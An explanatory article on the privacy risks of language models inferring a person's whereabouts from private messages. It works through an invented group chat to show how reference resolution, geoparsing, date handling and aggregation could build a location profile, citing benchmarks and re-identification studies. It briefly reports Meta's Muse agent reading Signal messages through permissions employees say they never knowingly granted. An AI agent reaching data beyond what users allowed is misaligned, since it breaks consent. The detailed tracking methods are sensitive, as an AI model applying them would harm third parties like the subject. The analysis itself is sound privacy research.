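# Privacy risks when language models infer a person's location and movements from private messages

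## What it means to infer a person's location from messages

In an invented exchange, Maya texts her brother Daniel, "Is Lena coming on Sunday?", and he answers, "No, she's at her mum's until the stitches come out." Neither message names a place. But if Daniel wrote in March that Lena's mother had moved to a flat beside the harbour in Whitby, anyone who can search his messages can tell where Lena is staying this week and roughly when she will leave, even though she took no part in the conversation.

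Working this out is *location inference*, which means establishing where a person is, was or will be from evidence that does not state it outright. Friends and relatives do it without noticing. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also do it, over years of messages that no person would have the patience to reread. The *subject* is the person whose location someone infers, and may be the writer of a message, its recipient or somebody they mention. Lena is also a *third party*, a person who appears in messages but neither uses the model nor agreed to its use. Enough dated findings about her would form a *location profile*, a record of the places she goes and her routines. Location inference is separate from taking a location from GPS, mobile network records or the timing of messages, none of which requires reading the messages.

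### Where, when and how exactly

Some messages state a location, such as "Lena's in Whitby." A computer must still work out which Whitby is meant, because many places share a name. Nizzoli, Avvenuti and colleagues (2020), in *Geo-Semantic-Parsing*, found 5,331 entries for "Rome", spread over six continents, in GeoNames, a public database of places. *Geoparsing* is the task of finding place names in text and matching them to locations on a map.

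A message that only implies a location contains no place name to match. The clue may be a relationship ("her mum's"), a routine ("same café as always") or a single local word. *No Place to Hide* (Rusert, Khalid and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "hawkeyes", the nickname of the University of Iowa's sports teams, which appears mostly in tweets from around Iowa City. Some words indicate a place only temporarily. In the same data, "nationals" indicated the town of Knoxville, Iowa, during a motor race in the summer of 2017, but by October people all over the state were using it about baseball.

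A place mentioned in a message may not be where anyone is. *A Survey of Location Prediction on Twitter* (Zheng, Han and Sun, 2017) distinguishes between a user's home, the place they posted from and the places they mention, which can include a city they left years ago or a restaurant they would like to try. Tense matters just as much. "When she was still in Leeds" is about the past and is mainly useful to someone reconstructing her life. From "She flies back on the ninth", a reader could work out where to wait for her, if her plans don't change. Messages also go out of date. Daniel's message about the stitches was true when he sent it, but it will still be on both phones in two weeks, when it is no longer true.

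Inferred locations vary in precision. A remark about the clocks going back may narrow a person's location to a few countries, a local team to a city, and "the flat above the bakery" to a building, if the reader knows the street. According to Zheng and colleagues, researchers express a home as an administrative region, a cell in a grid laid over the earth or a pair of coordinates, and commonly accept a guess as correct if it falls within 100 miles, about the distance from London to Birmingham. A guess that far off could still be used to choose which regional advertisement to show someone, but not to find their home.

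How precisely a message reveals someone's location also depends on what the reader already knows. A stranger who reads "she's gone back up north for a bit" can narrow her location only to about a third of England, while a former partner who has spent Christmas at her mother's can narrow it to an exact address.

### Contextual integrity

Daniel did nothing wrong by telling Maya, and Lena may have been glad he passed the word on. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposed *contextual integrity* as a test of privacy. Under this test, people keep their privacy when information about them flows by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. If privacy meant secrecy instead, Daniel's message would count as a loss of Lena's privacy, and most talk about friends would count as a loss of theirs. Nissenbaum developed the test to explain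 why people object to surveillance in public, where nobody is keeping anything secret.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things one has to specify to judge a flow of information: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes. Here Lena is the subject, Daniel the sender and Maya the recipient. The information is Lena's whereabouts, with a strong hint about her health. The terms are those of family talk, so Maya may plan her Sunday around the information but would not pass it to a stranger.

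Changing one of the five may change the verdict. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies the theory to chatbots that remember earlier conversations, describes a user who asks for health advice and later has the same system draft an email to a colleague. If the medical details appear in the email, they have moved into a setting with different norms, even though the system obtained them properly. The same could happen to Lena if she and Maya work together and Maya's assistant, drafting a note about the rota, includes the fact that Lena is recovering at her mother's.

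The theory has some difficulty with inference. Nissenbaum describes a food chain in which analysts derive higher-order data from lower-order data, and she asks whether the norms for the lower-order data are enough to govern what is derived from it. Maya learned about the Whitby flat in March and the stitches in June, both in acceptable conversations. Neither conversation settled whether someone else may run a search that combines the two facts.

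Restricting "location data" as a sensitive category would be simpler, but Daniel's messages are not location data until someone draws the inference. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) rejects the view that categories should be abandoned altogether because AI can infer "everything from everything". Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that many claims about what AI can infer rest on forcing a complex trait to fit data that barely represent it, and that regulators should ask for proof before accepting them. They still want rules that consider the people involved and the purpose as well as the type of data. Inferences about location are fairly easy to check, since a person either was in Whitby on Tuesday or was not, while "employability" has no such clear answer.

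The theory of contextual integrity cannot supply norms where none have formed. *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) points out that this kind of analysis works from a snapshot of norms that keep shifting. People have long-standing expectations about what a friend may repeat, but hardly any yet about what a friend's software may read.

### Who might run a model over private messages

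The model most likely to infer a person's location from private messages is the user's own assistant, and it could do so without anyone intending harm. Apple's Siri AI can find a restaurant recommendation in old messages or a hotel confirmation number in old emails, according to eWeek's *Apple Unveils New 'Siri AI' After Years of Delays*. An assistant that can do that has the access it would need to answer "Where's Lena this week?" Users do not always choose to grant such access. *Privacy is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) cites a July 2025 update that automatically gave Google's Gemini access to Phone, Messages and WhatsApp data on users' phones.

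A partner who knows the passcode, or shares a tablet that also shows the messages, can question the same assistant or copy the history into another one. Partners could always scroll through a phone, but with a model they can avoid hours of reading and fill gaps in the results from their own knowledge. An employer who manages a work phone or company chat account may have similar access. The employer may know less about the people mentioned than a partner would, but has more formal power over the employee.

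Some companies also have access to private messages. A messaging platform without end-to-end encryption can process messages on its own servers, and an app can read whatever the phone's permissions allow. Chatbot providers hold the private messages that users paste in when they want help with a reply.

Police who seize a phone can obtain its whole message history at once, including what the owner's friends wrote about people who aren't suspected of anything. Thieves can also run a model over leaked data. Mireshghallah and Li list a February 2025 breach at the chatbot service OmniGPT that exposed more than 34 million user messages. Those were conversations with a chatbot, so the breach shows how much text one leak can release, but not how often thieves obtain messages between friends.

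In one classification of privacy incidents, the typical victim of inference is a bystander and the person who learns the fact is a malicious user. The same study reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that about 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with the direct exposure of chats. The remaining 8% or so covered inference, leaks through AI agents and the gathering of scattered public facts.

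### Why end-to-end encryption does not help on the device

WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage all use end-to-end encryption, which Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*. The sender's phone scrambles the message, the platform passes on text it cannot read, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it with a secret key stored on that phone. Nobody besides the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about the content, including whether it contains a particular word. A company server that learned only "Lena is at her mother's" would break this guarantee.

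But the guarantee covers a message only in transit. On the sender's and recipient's devices, the message is readable text so that people can read it, and software with permission to see the screen or notifications can read it too.

Meta's employees encountered this with Muse, an AI agent (a model that can act for its user in other programs) that the company launched in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, relays a Reuters investigation in which one employee received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal. She wrote that she had never given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta replied that Android users have to opt in to notification access and that employees test versions the public does not get. These accounts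 conflict on consent, but Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions*, reports that Muse could read the messages without connecting to Signal. Meta attributed some other alarming messages from Muse to hallucination, in which a model produces false statements. An assistant could confidently give the wrong location for a person in the same way.

Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, raises the same concern about the assistants that Apple and Google now build into their operating systems. Once an assistant has captured what is on the screen, Signal no longer controls where the text goes, and everyone in the conversation loses privacy. Even if Daniel switched off every AI feature he has, his message would still be on Maya's phone, under her settings, and Lena, who neither sent nor received it, has no setting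 to change.

Knodel and colleagues recommend processing messages on the device wherever possible, because this can keep the platform and other outsiders from seeing the content. It offers no protection from a jealous partner who is holding the device.

### Private messages and public posts

Much of the research on locating people from text uses public posts, chiefly from Twitter (now X). Private messages should reveal more, because people tell friends things they would not post, such as who has moved out, who is staying with whom and which week the house will be empty. They also write a great deal about people who are not in the conversation. The careful users whom Rusert and colleagues had in mind could leave place names out of their own tweets, but they could not edit what a friend wrote about them in a private message.

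Private messages are also harder to follow, because correspondents leave out whatever they both know. Maya and Daniel know the address of "her mum's", but other readers don't. Zheng and colleagues note that even tweets, which have a public audience, can baffle readers who lack the context. The missing information may be elsewhere in the message history, as with the remark about the harbour in March, or the two may only have said it aloud. A result from public posts could therefore be too high or too low for private messages. Much depends on who is trying to infer the location, because a partner can supply the missing context, while a thief with a leaked file often cannot.

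### Locating people from text before language models

Han, Cook and Baldwin (2014) define text-based geolocation as automatically predicting a user's location from the content of their messages. Twitter attracted this research because so few users shared their position; in one large sample from 2009 and 2010, fewer than 0.42% of tweets carried coordinates. In an influential 2010 paper, *You Are Where You Tweet*, Cheng, Caverlee and Lee took 130,689 American users who had named their city and counted how often each word came from each city. They then predicted a new user's city by combining the evidence from all the words that user had written. "Rockets", for example, suggested Houston, which has NASA's space centre and a basketball team of that name. The basic version placed only about 10% of test users within 100 miles of their true location, because most words are equally common everywhere.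 The share rose to 51% when Cheng and colleagues kept only words with a strong local concentration and smoothed the figures for towns with few tweets. Their test users had each posted at least 1,000 tweets. Nine years later, Rusert and colleagues tried to locate single tweets, testing only those without any place name. Their program used the one most telling word or hashtag in each tweet, and correctly located close to half a million tweets by more than 20,000 people in four US states. Both methods learn from many people who have disclosed their city, then predict the city of whoever wrote the text. Neither would have worked on Daniel's message, which contains no local word and is not about Daniel.

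## How models work out who is meant, where they are and when

To work out where Lena is, a language model must decide who is meant, identify the place and date, check whether a planned visit happened and update any details that have since changed. A model may do all of this in one pass, but researchers usually test the steps separately.

Some memory software for assistants performs several of these steps explicitly. The system in *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) works out who or what each mention in a conversation refers to, turns phrases such as "last week" into dates, records who said or did what, and tags people and locations. It does this while storing the conversation, before anyone asks where someone is.

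### A group chat about someone who isn't in it

In July 2026, Maya, Daniel and their friends Priya and Tom are arranging a pub quiz in a group chat. Lena usually plays too, but she isn't in the group.

On Friday 3 July Daniel writes, "Bean's stitches are out! She's at her mum's till Sunday." The next day Priya asks, "Is she in for the quiz Thursday? Usual place, 7," and Daniel answers, "Can't, she's got an interview in Richmond that day." On Sunday Tom adds, "My sister Hana's got one on Friday. Interview season!" On Monday Maya drops out of the quiz: "I'm at mum's all week, count me out."

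On Wednesday 8 July, Daniel writes, "They've moved Bean's interview to Friday, so she's coming tomorrow after all." Late on Thursday evening, Priya writes, "Second place!! Bean got the whole geography round." On Friday, Tom writes, "She got there, but the District line was a nightmare," and on Saturday, Maya asks, "So did she get it?"

Daniel's phone also holds his separate messages with Maya, including the March message about the flat in Whitby and the June one about Lena's stitches. Suppose someone asks an assistant with access to all of this where Lena was between 3 and 11 July.

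### Who is meant

*Reference resolution* is the task of deciding which person a name, nickname or pronoun refers to. Nobody in the group explained who "Bean" was. But in June Daniel told Maya that Lena was at her mother's until her stitches came out, and in July he told the group that Bean's stitches were out and she was at her mum's. The two descriptions match, so Bean is very probably Lena. If so, Priya's "Is she in for the quiz?" also refers to Lena.

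The meaning of "mum's" depends on who writes it. When Maya says she is at mum's, she means the home of the mother she shares with Daniel. When Daniel writes "her mum's", he means Lena's mother's flat in Whitby. A model that lost track of who wrote each message could place Maya in Whitby, or Lena's mother in the wrong town.

Pronouns in short public texts are now fairly easy for the best models to interpret. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested more than 40 model configurations and 73 people on 174 Reddit comments containing a form of "they". The task was to decide whether the word meant a group, one particular person or an unspecified person, the same problem as "they" in Daniel's message about the interview. Some comments made sense only with the rest of the thread. In one, "them" referred to an artist the writer had mentioned earlier. The best model, Kimi K3, was right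 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators, and only one person did better than the model. But the task was to classify the referent, not name it, and Hartmann left out comments that were truly ambiguous.

Group conversations are harder to interpret. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems, which store and look up parts of a conversation so that a model does not have to reread all of it. The test used long workplace conversations, written by GPT-5, among teams in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. Some questions used "I" or "my", so the answer depended on who was asking. Others used a word that meant different things to different colleagues, such as "token", which is a unit of text to one team and a login credential to another. In a family's messages, "Mum's" can likewise mean different homes depending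 on who writes it.

The best system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of all questions correctly. No system exceeded 47% on the first-person questions or 38% on those about words with several meanings. Plain keyword search, which ranks messages by the words they share with the question, reached 43.2% overall and beat most of the memory systems. Most errors occurred because the search missed the relevant message, which happened on 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system. On another 7% to 24%, the model had the message and still answered wrongly. In Lena's case, a keyword search for "Bean" would miss the message about her mother's flat because it doesn't contain the nickname.

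A current assistant could probably do better with an ordinary chat than these scores suggest. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if a basic search system had failed to answer it, and they built the memories with GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. The conversations were also artificial and about work. The reasons for failure apply to private messages better than the percentages do.

A later system, *SPEAKERMEM-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is designed to correct the confusion between people. It stores every message word for word with its writer and time, along with notes about each person and about the group. Each note names both the person who supplied the information and the person it concerns. For "Bean's stitches are out", the note would name Daniel as the source and Lena as the person concerned.

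The system answered 47.9% of the GroupMemBench questions correctly, compared with 44.6% for keyword search. On SocialMemBench, a set of questions about social groups, it scored 69.2%, while the same model scored 69.4% when given the whole conversation and no memory system. Careful record-keeping may therefore add little when a chat is short enough to fit into a model's input, but it matters more for years of messages. Zheng, Tang and colleagues say that their system relies on an accurate list of members and that aliases remain difficult, so it could still fail to work out who "Bean" is.

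### Which place

Nobody says in the group chat where "her mum's" is, so the model needs Daniel's message from March. A map can show where Whitby and its harbour are, but not that Lena's mother lives in the flat.

The model can't find "usual place" on a map, so it has to look for mentions of earlier quizzes. In April, Priya wrote that she had booked "our table at the Lantern", a pub in York. *Semantic Anchoring in Agentic Memory* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to book "the same place as last time" and the system finds the hotel from the previous stay. The paper's method was still unreliable when people were sarcastic, corrected themselves mid-sentence or had the same name as someone else.

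"Richmond" has the opposite problem, because maps list several places with that name. One is a market town in North Yorkshire, about 40 miles from York, and another is in south-west London, more than 200 miles from the first. Lena's connections with Yorkshire make the market town more likely, but people travel for interviews, so London is still possible.

Most geoparsing research deals with explicit names like this one. In *Coordinates from Context*, Masis and O'Connor (2025) instead studied descriptions that locate a place relative to others, such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". "A flat beside the harbour in Whitby" is another such description. They used 1,000 descriptions from English Wikipedia and separated two abilities that earlier tests had combined.

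To test knowledge, researchers gave three open models a place's name and country and asked for its coordinates. The answers were off by 215 to 326 km on average. To test reasoning, the researchers withheld the name and supplied a description, together with the coordinates of the places it mentioned. The average error fell to between 36 and 92 km. The models were much better at working out a location from known points than at recalling coordinates.

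A map service can make up for a model's weak memory for coordinates. When Masis and O'Connor used Google Maps to look up the places mentioned and a model they had trained for the task to do the reasoning, the average error was 241 km. It rose to 628 km when a language model supplied the coordinates instead. Both averages are large, and models sometimes made elementary errors such as dropping a minus sign, which puts a place in the wrong hemisphere. Newer models may know more geography, but that knowledge matters less when an assistant can look places up on a map.

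How well these results apply to messages depends on the wording. Wikipedia's editors write for strangers and name their landmarks, so their descriptions are easier to locate than a phrase like "the usual place". But a description of a river or a district can cover a large area, while a friend's remark may refer to a single building. Masis and O'Connor warn that people could apply such methods to personal writing and expose where its writers are.

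A program can also score well in this field and still make errors that would matter to Lena. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) describes earlier work in which a specially trained Llama 2 model placed 90% of named places within 161 km (100 miles) of their true location, the usual limit. York, Whitby and the Yorkshire Richmond all lie within 50 miles of one another, so a program could confuse any two of them and still be counted as correct. In 2020, Nizzoli and colleagues adopted a stricter limit of 50 km, which would separate the three towns but not the pub from Lena's home. On almost 10,000 tweets, their program scored 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong places and missed ones, and its competitors scored no more than 0.55.

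### When, and whether it happened

Every message has a timestamp, which the model can use to work out relative dates. Daniel wrote "till Sunday" on Friday 3 July, so he meant 5 July. Priya's "Thursday", written on a Saturday, is 9 July, and Daniel's "that day" refers to the day she asked about.

Memory systems record phrases about time in different ways. *ContextFact* (2026) adds the calendar date beside the original phrase, but leaves the phrase alone if it is ambiguous. *Chronos* (2026) gives each event a start and an end, so a vague word such as "recently" becomes a range of possible dates. A range is often a more accurate record of someone's whereabouts. For example, Daniel's "till Sunday" doesn't show whether Lena left that morning or that night.

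The time of a message can also differ from the time of the event it describes. Priya reported the quiz result late on Thursday, when Lena may already have been on her way home. *RaMem* (2026) therefore stores conversation and event times separately, and warns that the dates a model extracts from the text can be unreliable.

In GroupMemBench, the best systems answered 54.9% of the questions about time correctly. Almost all of the difficulty lay in finding the right message rather than in converting a word like "tomorrow" into a date. Every method that Yang and colleagues tested was highly accurate once it had found the message.

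The model must also distinguish plans from events. *TimelineAgent* (2026) describes a system for assembling timelines from many documents, and requires that every event on a timeline actually happened. When Daniel says on Wednesday that Lena is coming to the quiz, he is describing a plan. Priya's message on Thursday night that Bean got the whole geography round implies that she came.

No one confirms that Lena left Whitby on Sunday as planned. Daniel reported her at her mother's on Friday 3 July, and she was in York by Thursday evening, so she must have travelled between those times. A careful answer would give that range and mention Sunday as the likely day. Neither GroupMemBench nor GroupAssistBench, a test on real group chats, reports a separate score for distinguishing plans from completed events, so it is hard to say how often models get this right.

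### When a later message changes the answer

On Saturday 4 July, the best answer to "Where will Lena be on Thursday?" was Richmond, but Daniel's message on Wednesday changed it to the Lantern. The old message is still in the history. It matches the question better than Daniel's correction does because it was a direct reply to Priya's question about Thursday, while the correction refers to the day only as "tomorrow".

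*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations. Its benchmark, GroupAssistBench, contains 80,299 messages from 50 Chinese group chats in which members could call on an assistant. In one chat, nine people plan a trip for 1 May, then move the departure to 30 April to avoid the crowds. The questions don't indicate that anything has changed. Models are scored on the share of required facts they recover.

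Given the whole earlier history, GPT-5.6 Terra recovered 69% of the facts when the answer depended on a single piece of information, 44% when it had to combine several pieces, and 38% when one of those pieces had replaced another. A memory system called EverMemOS did best on replaced information, at 56%. These chats are closer to private messages than anything else tested here, because real people wrote them for one another. But the members knew that an assistant was in the group, and the researchers rewrote the messages to remove personal information.

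Scores on questions about updated information vary greatly between tests. No system tested on GroupMemBench answered more than 27.1% of these questions correctly. Mem0, a widely used memory system, got 4.7% because it added new statements without retiring the old ones. SpeakerMem-R1 answered 80.2% of the update questions correctly on EverMemBench, another set of group conversations. Part of the gap is probably because Yang and colleagues chose questions for GroupMemBench that a simpler system had failed. An assistant's score on one test therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would handle Daniel's correction.

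When something changes, SpeakerMem-R1 keeps the earlier version and links it to the new one, which helps it answer questions about the past. Lena's abandoned plan to be in Richmond on 9 July therefore stays in the record, along with the fact that she changed it.

### Two readings left open

Tom's message on Friday, "She got there, but the District line was a nightmare," could be about Lena or his sister Hana, who both had interviews that day. Tom is more likely to have heard from Hana, but the group has been discussing Lena all week, and a branch of the London Underground's District line ends at Richmond.

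The person a model thinks Tom means affects the place it infers. If Tom means Lena, she was in London on Friday and her interview was in the London Richmond. If he means Hana, his message contains no information about Lena, and her interview could still have been in the Yorkshire town. Maya's question on Saturday, "So did she get it?", could also be about either woman, so it doesn't settle which one Tom meant.

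A good answer would give both readings, but models have had trouble with this. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) found that models could work out whom a pronoun referred to, and could also recognise when the referent was unclear, but could not do both well at the same time. According to Hartmann's account of that study, a model asked directly for the referent will give an answer without first considering whether there is one. "Where was Lena on Friday?" is that kind of question, and a model that replied "London" would sound confident but could be wrong.

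Models do better when the information is missing altogether. In GroupMemBench, most systems correctly declined to answer at least three-quarters of the questions about facts that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Lena's case differs because there is plenty of information about Friday, but it points to two places.

The chat supports the following record of Lena's movements.

| Date | Place | Support in the messages |
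|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 July | Her mother's flat, Whitby | Daniel reports it as current |
| Sunday 5 July | Leaving Whitby | A plan, and nobody confirms the day |
| Thursday 9 July, evening | The Lantern, York | Priya's message implies that she was there |
| Friday 10 July | Richmond, in London or Yorkshire | A plan, with no clear report that she went |

### Predicting the next place

Researchers also ask models to predict places that nobody has mentioned. In next-place prediction, a model receives a list of someone's past visits and guesses where they will go next. The data usually come from check-ins, which people create by recording in an app that they are at a café, shop or station.

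Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2024), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Next Location Predictors*, asked 15 models to predict where a person would go next, without training them for the task. They used data from New York, Tokyo and the Italian city of Ferrara, and normally gave the models 21 past visits per person and asked for five guesses. With 21 visits, the best model's guesses included the true next place about 34% of the time in New York and Tokyo. A longer history raised the best result to 36.2%.

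The models mostly picked from the lists they were given of the person's earlier and recent visits. In New York, every correct prediction was a place on those lists. When Beneduce and colleagues withheld the earlier visits, accuracy fell by 58% on average. Models that named a place outside the lists produced codes that looked like real place identifiers but matched no existing place.

Newer models do better, for much the same reason. In *Think Before You Act*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 summarize each person's routines and guess the purpose of their next outing, such as dinner or shopping. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, then ranked 30 candidate places. The correct place was among the top five for 41% to 53% of trips, depending on the region. In the data from California and Nevada, the first guess was right 21% of the time. When Liu and colleagues offered only nearby places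 the person had not visited before, this share fell to 1%.

These experiments therefore show that models can recognise a routine, but give little reason to think they can predict a new destination. After months of Thursday quizzes, a model could reasonably guess that Lena would be at the Lantern on 9 July. It would have had no reason to guess Richmond before Daniel mentioned the interview. Private messages contain fewer exact visits than a check-in history but, unlike check-ins, they contain plans, so they may reveal an unusual trip that a model working only from past visits would miss.

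### Recovering missing trips

A model can also try to fill gaps in a person's past movements. Lena was in Whitby on Friday and in York the following Thursday, so she made a journey that nobody described. The most direct recent test of this skill is Wang and Yang's *Can Compact Open-Weight Large Language Models Recover Mobility Events from Incomplete Trajectories?* (2026), which used 30 flights from American phone location data for January 2022. Simple rules based on distance, duration, speed and sightings at two airports had identified the flights in the complete data. The researchers then deleted the sightings near the departure airport, the arrival airport or both.

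The researchers tested two small models that can run on a person's own computer, Gemma 4 E2B and Llama 3.2 3B. A model first had to choose which gap between two sightings contained the flight. It then received the five airports nearest to each end of that gap and had to choose the departure and arrival airports. The test used four versions of the instructions, for a total of 720 attempts.

The models chose the correct gap in 9.2% of attempts, the correct departure airport in 31.4% and the correct arrival airport in 10.7%. They got all three right in only 14 attempts, or 1.9%. More detailed instructions raised the share with both airports correct only slightly, to 3.3% at best. The instructions told the models that a flight had taken place and did not allow "unknown" as an airport, which pushed them to give an answer.

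These results are good evidence that small models shouldn't be trusted to reconstruct a trip when the most useful coordinates are missing, but weak evidence about anything else. Wang and Yang say the results may not apply to larger models, and all 720 attempts concern the same 30 flights. Messages also supply different clues from coordinates. "Just landed, see you at seven" would show that the sender had taken a flight missing from the coordinates, although it might not show which airport.

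### Why separate scores do not add up to a whole answer

To answer the question about Lena, an assistant has to identify the person, find the place, fix the date, tell a plan from an event and use the latest information. Suppose that it gets each of these five steps right 90% of the time and that an error in one step makes no difference to the chance of an error in another. The chance of getting everything right is then

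0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%.

In practice, errors tend to be related, because a confusing message may cause trouble at every step. If each of the five steps is 90% accurate, the assistant would answer 90% of questions correctly if all the errors fell on the same questions, and 50% if no two errors fell on the same question. Based on the five separate scores alone, its overall accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

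Multiplying the flight study's three rates, 9.2%, 31.4% and 10.7%, gives 0.3%, but the models got everything right in 1.9% of attempts, about six times as often. The correct calculation uses the success rate among cases that passed the previous step. Of the 66 attempts with the correct gap, 14 also had both airports right, which is 21.2%, and 21.2% of 9.2% is 1.9%. Most published tests of language skills do not report this rate. They give each step a clean input, whereas in a real chain each step receives the previous step's output. In the flight study, a model that chose the wrong gap also received airports near the wrong points.

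Improving one step can make the final answer worse. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) cites an experiment on checking facts in dialogue, in which a program replaced pronouns with predicted names. This raised the share of relevant documents it found from 57% to 67% but lowered the accuracy of its final verdicts from 44.1% to 42.7%. Some of the names were probably wrong, and the later steps treated them as correct.

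The way a question is asked also affects whether a system uses what it has stored. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems often failed to use a fact in an open-ended task, such as drafting a reminder for the group, even when they could recall it. When a question named the fact directly, four of the six systems found 84% to 100% of the facts they had missed during such tasks. This matters for privacy because someone who wants to know where Lena is will ask directly.

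That person may also be able to do some of the steps without the assistant. A former partner already knows that Bean is Lena and where her mother lives, so the assistant has to do only three of the five steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 59% to 73%.

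## Why scattered remarks add up to a record of movements

The group chat's messages yield four dated entries on Lena's movements for eight days in July, though nobody in the chat set out to record them. Combining facts that reveal little on their own into a revealing record is called *aggregation*. Each clue rules out some of the people or places a message could be about. Putting the dated places in order also shows journeys and habits that no single message describes. American lawyers call one version of this argument the mosaic theory.

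### Narrowing a million people to one

Suppose a thief has a leaked chat from a city of one million people and wants to identify "Wren". Her friends' messages show that she teaches in a primary school, lives near the last stop of a particular tram line and rides a motorbike. The table uses invented figures for how common each trait is.

| Clue | True of | People left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches in a primary school | 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 7.64 |
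| Lives near the last tram stop | 1 in 100 | 50 | 6.64 |
| Rides a motorbike | 1 in 50 | about 1 | 5.64 |

In a population of one million, a clue that fits one person in 200 still leaves 5,000 people. Adding two more clues that fit one person in 100 and one in 50 leaves about one person, if the three clues are independent.

The last column gives the same result in bits, which EFF, an American digital rights group, uses to explain how facts identify people. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, and a fact true of a share p of the population provides −log₂(p) bits. Identifying one person among a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits, and the three clues together provide that many. Identifying one person among everyone in the world takes about 33.

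The same arithmetic narrows down places. Someone who knows that Lena is in Whitby could work out which home she is in from a few details. If the town had 6,000 homes, and 1 in 60 overlooked the harbour, 1 in 20 were above a shop and 1 in 5 had a blue front door, about one home would match all three details.

This assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that one being true makes another no more or less likely. Suppose the third message about Wren had shown that she has all of August off, rather than that she rides a motorbike. That might also be true of 1 person in 50, but nearly every primary school teacher has August off, so the thief would still have about 50 candidates. Clues can also overlap partly. In EFF's example, learning that someone is a Capricorn provides 3.58 bits of information on its own, but only 1.63 if you already know that the person was born in December. Job, neighbourhood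 and working hours tend to be related, so clues about one person will often provide less information together than the sum of their separate figures.

Even if the clues are true and independent, "about one" is an average. If Wren fits all three clues, an average of one other person among the remaining 999,999 residents will fit them too, and the chance that at least one does is 63%. A fourth independent clue that is true of 1 person in 20 would cut that chance to about 5%.

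A Los Angeles prosecutor made this mistake in a robbery trial in 1964. Witnesses had described a woman with a blonde ponytail and a bearded man in a yellow car. The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain how to multiply probabilities, supplied his own guesses for six traits and arrived at one chance in 12 million that a couple would have them all. The Supreme Court of California, in *People v. Collins* (1968), overturned the conviction. The prosecutor had no evidence for his guesses, and some of the traits overlapped, such as having a beard and having a moustache. Even if his figure had been right, the court calculated, there was a chance of over 40% that the area contained a second such couple. (This is lower than the 63% for Wren because the court assumed only that at least one couple matched, not that a particular couple did.)

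The court added that no formula could show that the witnesses had described the robbers correctly. Details in messages can also be wrong or out of date. If Wren sold her motorbike last year, a search that keeps only motorcyclists will discard her. Of the other 49 people who passed the first two tests, about one will ride a motorbike, so the thief may well end up with a single, wrong name.

A search can tolerate some false clues if it scores each candidate on how well all the clues fit, instead of discarding anyone who fails one. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) did this with film ratings from about 480,000 subscribers, which Netflix had published without names. The program gave more weight to rarely rated films and declared a match only if the best score was well above the second best. Eight ratings, two of them completely wrong, with dates up to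 14 days off, were enough to single out 99% of the records. So a few false clues may not protect someone if there are many true ones. But this method needs a large table of detailed records to compare the clues with, and the thief would first have to find one that covers Wren's city.

### How few places single out one person

Places and times make particularly good clues because few people's movements coincide for long. The best-known demonstration is *Unique in the Crowd*, a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues, which MIT News describes in *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?* They analysed 15 months of records from 1.5 million mobile phone users in a small European country. Each record gave the hour and the mast the phone had connected to, with a random number in place of the owner's name. For a sample of users, the researchers picked random points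 from each person's records and checked whether anyone else's records contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95% of the sample, and 11 were enough for everyone in it.

Half of the people were still unique in less precise data, where the time was accurate only to within 15 hours or the place only to within a group of 15 neighbouring masts.

Critics replied that people look unique only because the datasets are small, and that a larger one would include others who matched. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this with three months of phone records from one million people. Two points singled out 69% of them, three points 93% and four points 98%. One critic, El Emam, had estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar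 and colleagues proved that his method always gives the lowest possible estimate. When they applied it to a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

Researchers estimated with a model that four location points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million, but they could prove only that the figure is at least 22%, under some fairly mild assumptions. The results also differ between datasets. In phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people and that adding more points never raised the figure above about 80%. The dates and places of four purchases were also enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million credit card users, according to MIT News.

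The technology think tank ITIF objected in *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011) that a person can be unique in a dataset without being named. In the same way, you can recognise someone you have seen before without knowing that he is Bob. Identifying the person takes a second source that connects the record to a name.

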